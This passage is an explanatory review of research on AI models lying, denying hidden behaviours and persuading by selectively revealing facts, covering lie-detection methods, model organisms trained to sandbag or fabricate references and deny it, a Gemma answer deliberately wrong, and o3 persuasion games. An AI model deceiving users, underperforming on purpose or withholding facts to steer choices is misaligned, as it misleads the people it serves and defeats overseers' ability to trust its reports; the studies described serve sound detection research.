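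Since GPT-3.5 seldom confessed, Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for indirect signs. After a suspected lie, they asked the model up to 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. They put each question in a separate copy of the conversation and fed the answers into a simple formula that estimates the chance of a lie. They trained the formula on lies by GPT-3.5, but it also worked on other models and on lies that a model told while playing a salesperson. Even nonsense questions helped detect lies, and the researchers don't fully understand why. The method doesn't depend on the model accidentally revealing a fact that the listener lacks, but it requires many copies of the conversation, so a customer like Priya couldn't easily use it.

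Smith and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in models that researchers have trained to lie. They write that such models often don't try very hard to hide it, so asking "did you just lie to me" works extremely well. They state this from experience and don't give a rate. They also take these easy admissions as a sign that the lies weren't very strategic, since a model that lied for a purpose would have a reason to defend the lie.

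A model may even admit, without being asked, that it gave a wrong answer on purpose. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then explained that its answer was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably trying to refuse while following the format instruction. They acknowledge that it may instead have been trying to deceive the user and couldn't stop itself from adding a disclaimer, in which case a more capable model might succeed in deceiving.

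### Models trained to keep denying

Training can also make a model deny its behaviour. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute made 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. All were versions of two 27-billion-weight Qwen models. One kind does badly on purpose in maths when the question is in English, and another invents academic references about AI safety. When asked directly, each denies the behaviour, while its written reasoning shows that it knows. The researchers left out a further model because it didn't lie consistently enough to be useful.

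The researchers trained these models on about 2,000 questions each, including questions about the hidden behaviour, and edited the answers to fit. The result shows that a model can keep up a denial, but not how often one would do so without this training.

One of the 13 believes that the user is female, and it acts on this belief while denying it. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, although nothing in the request indicated the writer's sex. When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. A reader who knows French could catch the contradiction by comparing the two answers. Cooney and colleagues trained the model both to act on the belief and to deny having it, so this isn't a mistake about what the user knows. The contradiction is the same kind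 of evidence as the garage refusing £5,950 and then accepting £6,000.

Cooney and colleagues also tested automatic lie detectors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On models that had only been told to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, a detector that asks unrelated follow-up questions, like the 2023 method, did no better than guessing. One that asks the model whether it lied and then examines its activations reached 0.65. A judge that read the model's reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs.

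They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier studies of this kind used, is unreliable at describing itself. An admission or denial from such a model may therefore be weak evidence of what it was doing.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) offers some evidence on why a model might stand by a false answer. It compared how likely three models thought their answers were to be true with how confident they were in defending them. When the models deceived on instruction, their belief averaged 0.05 to 0.12, but their confidence in defending the answer was 0.21 to 0.52. Two of the models, from the Qwen and GLM families, showed a similar gap when they deceived without an instruction. These are the models' own ratings, so they don't show how long a model would keep defending a false answer under questioning.

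### Confession or the end of a performance?

Many tests of lying give the model a part to play, which makes a confession hard to interpret. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict what they believe, the model plays a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, and described its own posture and steady voice as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues told models after such scenarios that they could stop role-playing, and asked them to describe themselves, the models almost always dropped the part. They may never have been trying to fool anybody, even though dropping the part looks like a confession.

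When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instructions changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't hiding anything.

This ambiguity affects the figures that developers use. The AI company xAI, for example, includes MASK in its risk management framework. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's instructions looked like ones from real use. The models mostly judged them unrealistic, and the larger and newer ones were generally more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. A high rate of lying on such a test could therefore mean either that a model misleads people or that it plays a role well.

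### Persuading people without modelling them

A model may not need an accurate idea of what someone believes to give them a false impression. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human volunteers could change someone's mind by choosing which facts to reveal. Each game has nine facts, one for each of the three effects of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine, while the other player, the target, knows five.

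The four missing facts make the game difficult. Suppose the garage has a white, a blue and a green van and wants to sell the white one, but Priya prefers the blue one. If she learns that the white van has new tyres and that the blue one breaks her city's emissions rules, she'll choose the white van. But if she also learns that the green one is newer and has a warranty, she'll choose that instead. So the persuader has to reveal the first two facts and keep quiet about the other two.

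The persuader could see what the target knew and cared about in half of the conditions, and had to ask or infer it in the rest. Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target: a program that decides based only on the facts it has, people role-playing assigned preferences, and people with their own preferences. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

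| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| Program | People | 29 | 22 |
| People in a role | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People in a role | People | 34 | 35 |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43 | 94 |
| People with their own views | People | 37 | 54 |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see the target's state of mind and no better than chance when it couldn't. To work out what chance means here, imagine a persuader that reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some. Its probability of winning is:

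P(n) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first part is the chance of revealing neither of the two harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance of revealing both helpful ones, given that no harmful one was revealed. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6. When the target's mind was hidden, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game. Revealing five facts at random would win 7.4% of games, close to o3's 6%. People asked more questions than o3 (6.1 against 4.7) but revealed only 2.5 facts.

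When o3 had to persuade people and was not told what they knew or wanted, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game in the role-playing version. It still won 51% of those games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program would have accepted o3's proposal after only 2% of the same conversations, so o3 must have won people over in other ways. People volunteered what they knew and wanted. When two options looked equally good, they sometimes gave way, while the program always kept its first choice. o3 could also argue about what should matter to them, for example by suggesting that strict safety controls can hide problems.

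Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without a working model of how their beliefs and desires lead to their choices. They acknowledge that its failure against the program could also come from poor planning or from a partner that volunteers no information. The comparison with people is also less precise than it looks in the table. The 94% comes from 18 games, and in the last version the researchers discarded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences given in a survey.

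Winning these games isn't the same as deceiving someone. The persuaders withheld facts, but people in the role-playing version almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better. Some proposals suited both sides, so a target could be right to go along with o3.

The games also ended when the target made a choice, so nobody could look up the missing facts or come back a week later with a new question. The study therefore doesn't show whether a belief o3 had created would survive the kind of checking Priya could do, or whether o3's poor grasp of what people knew would then have exposed it.

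In the role-playing games with hidden minds, o3 told people an average of 4.4 facts when two would have been enough, so it probably often revealed something that favoured a rival proposal. About half of the people still chose the proposal o3 wanted, which suggests that revealing too much doesn't have to ruin an attempt to persuade.
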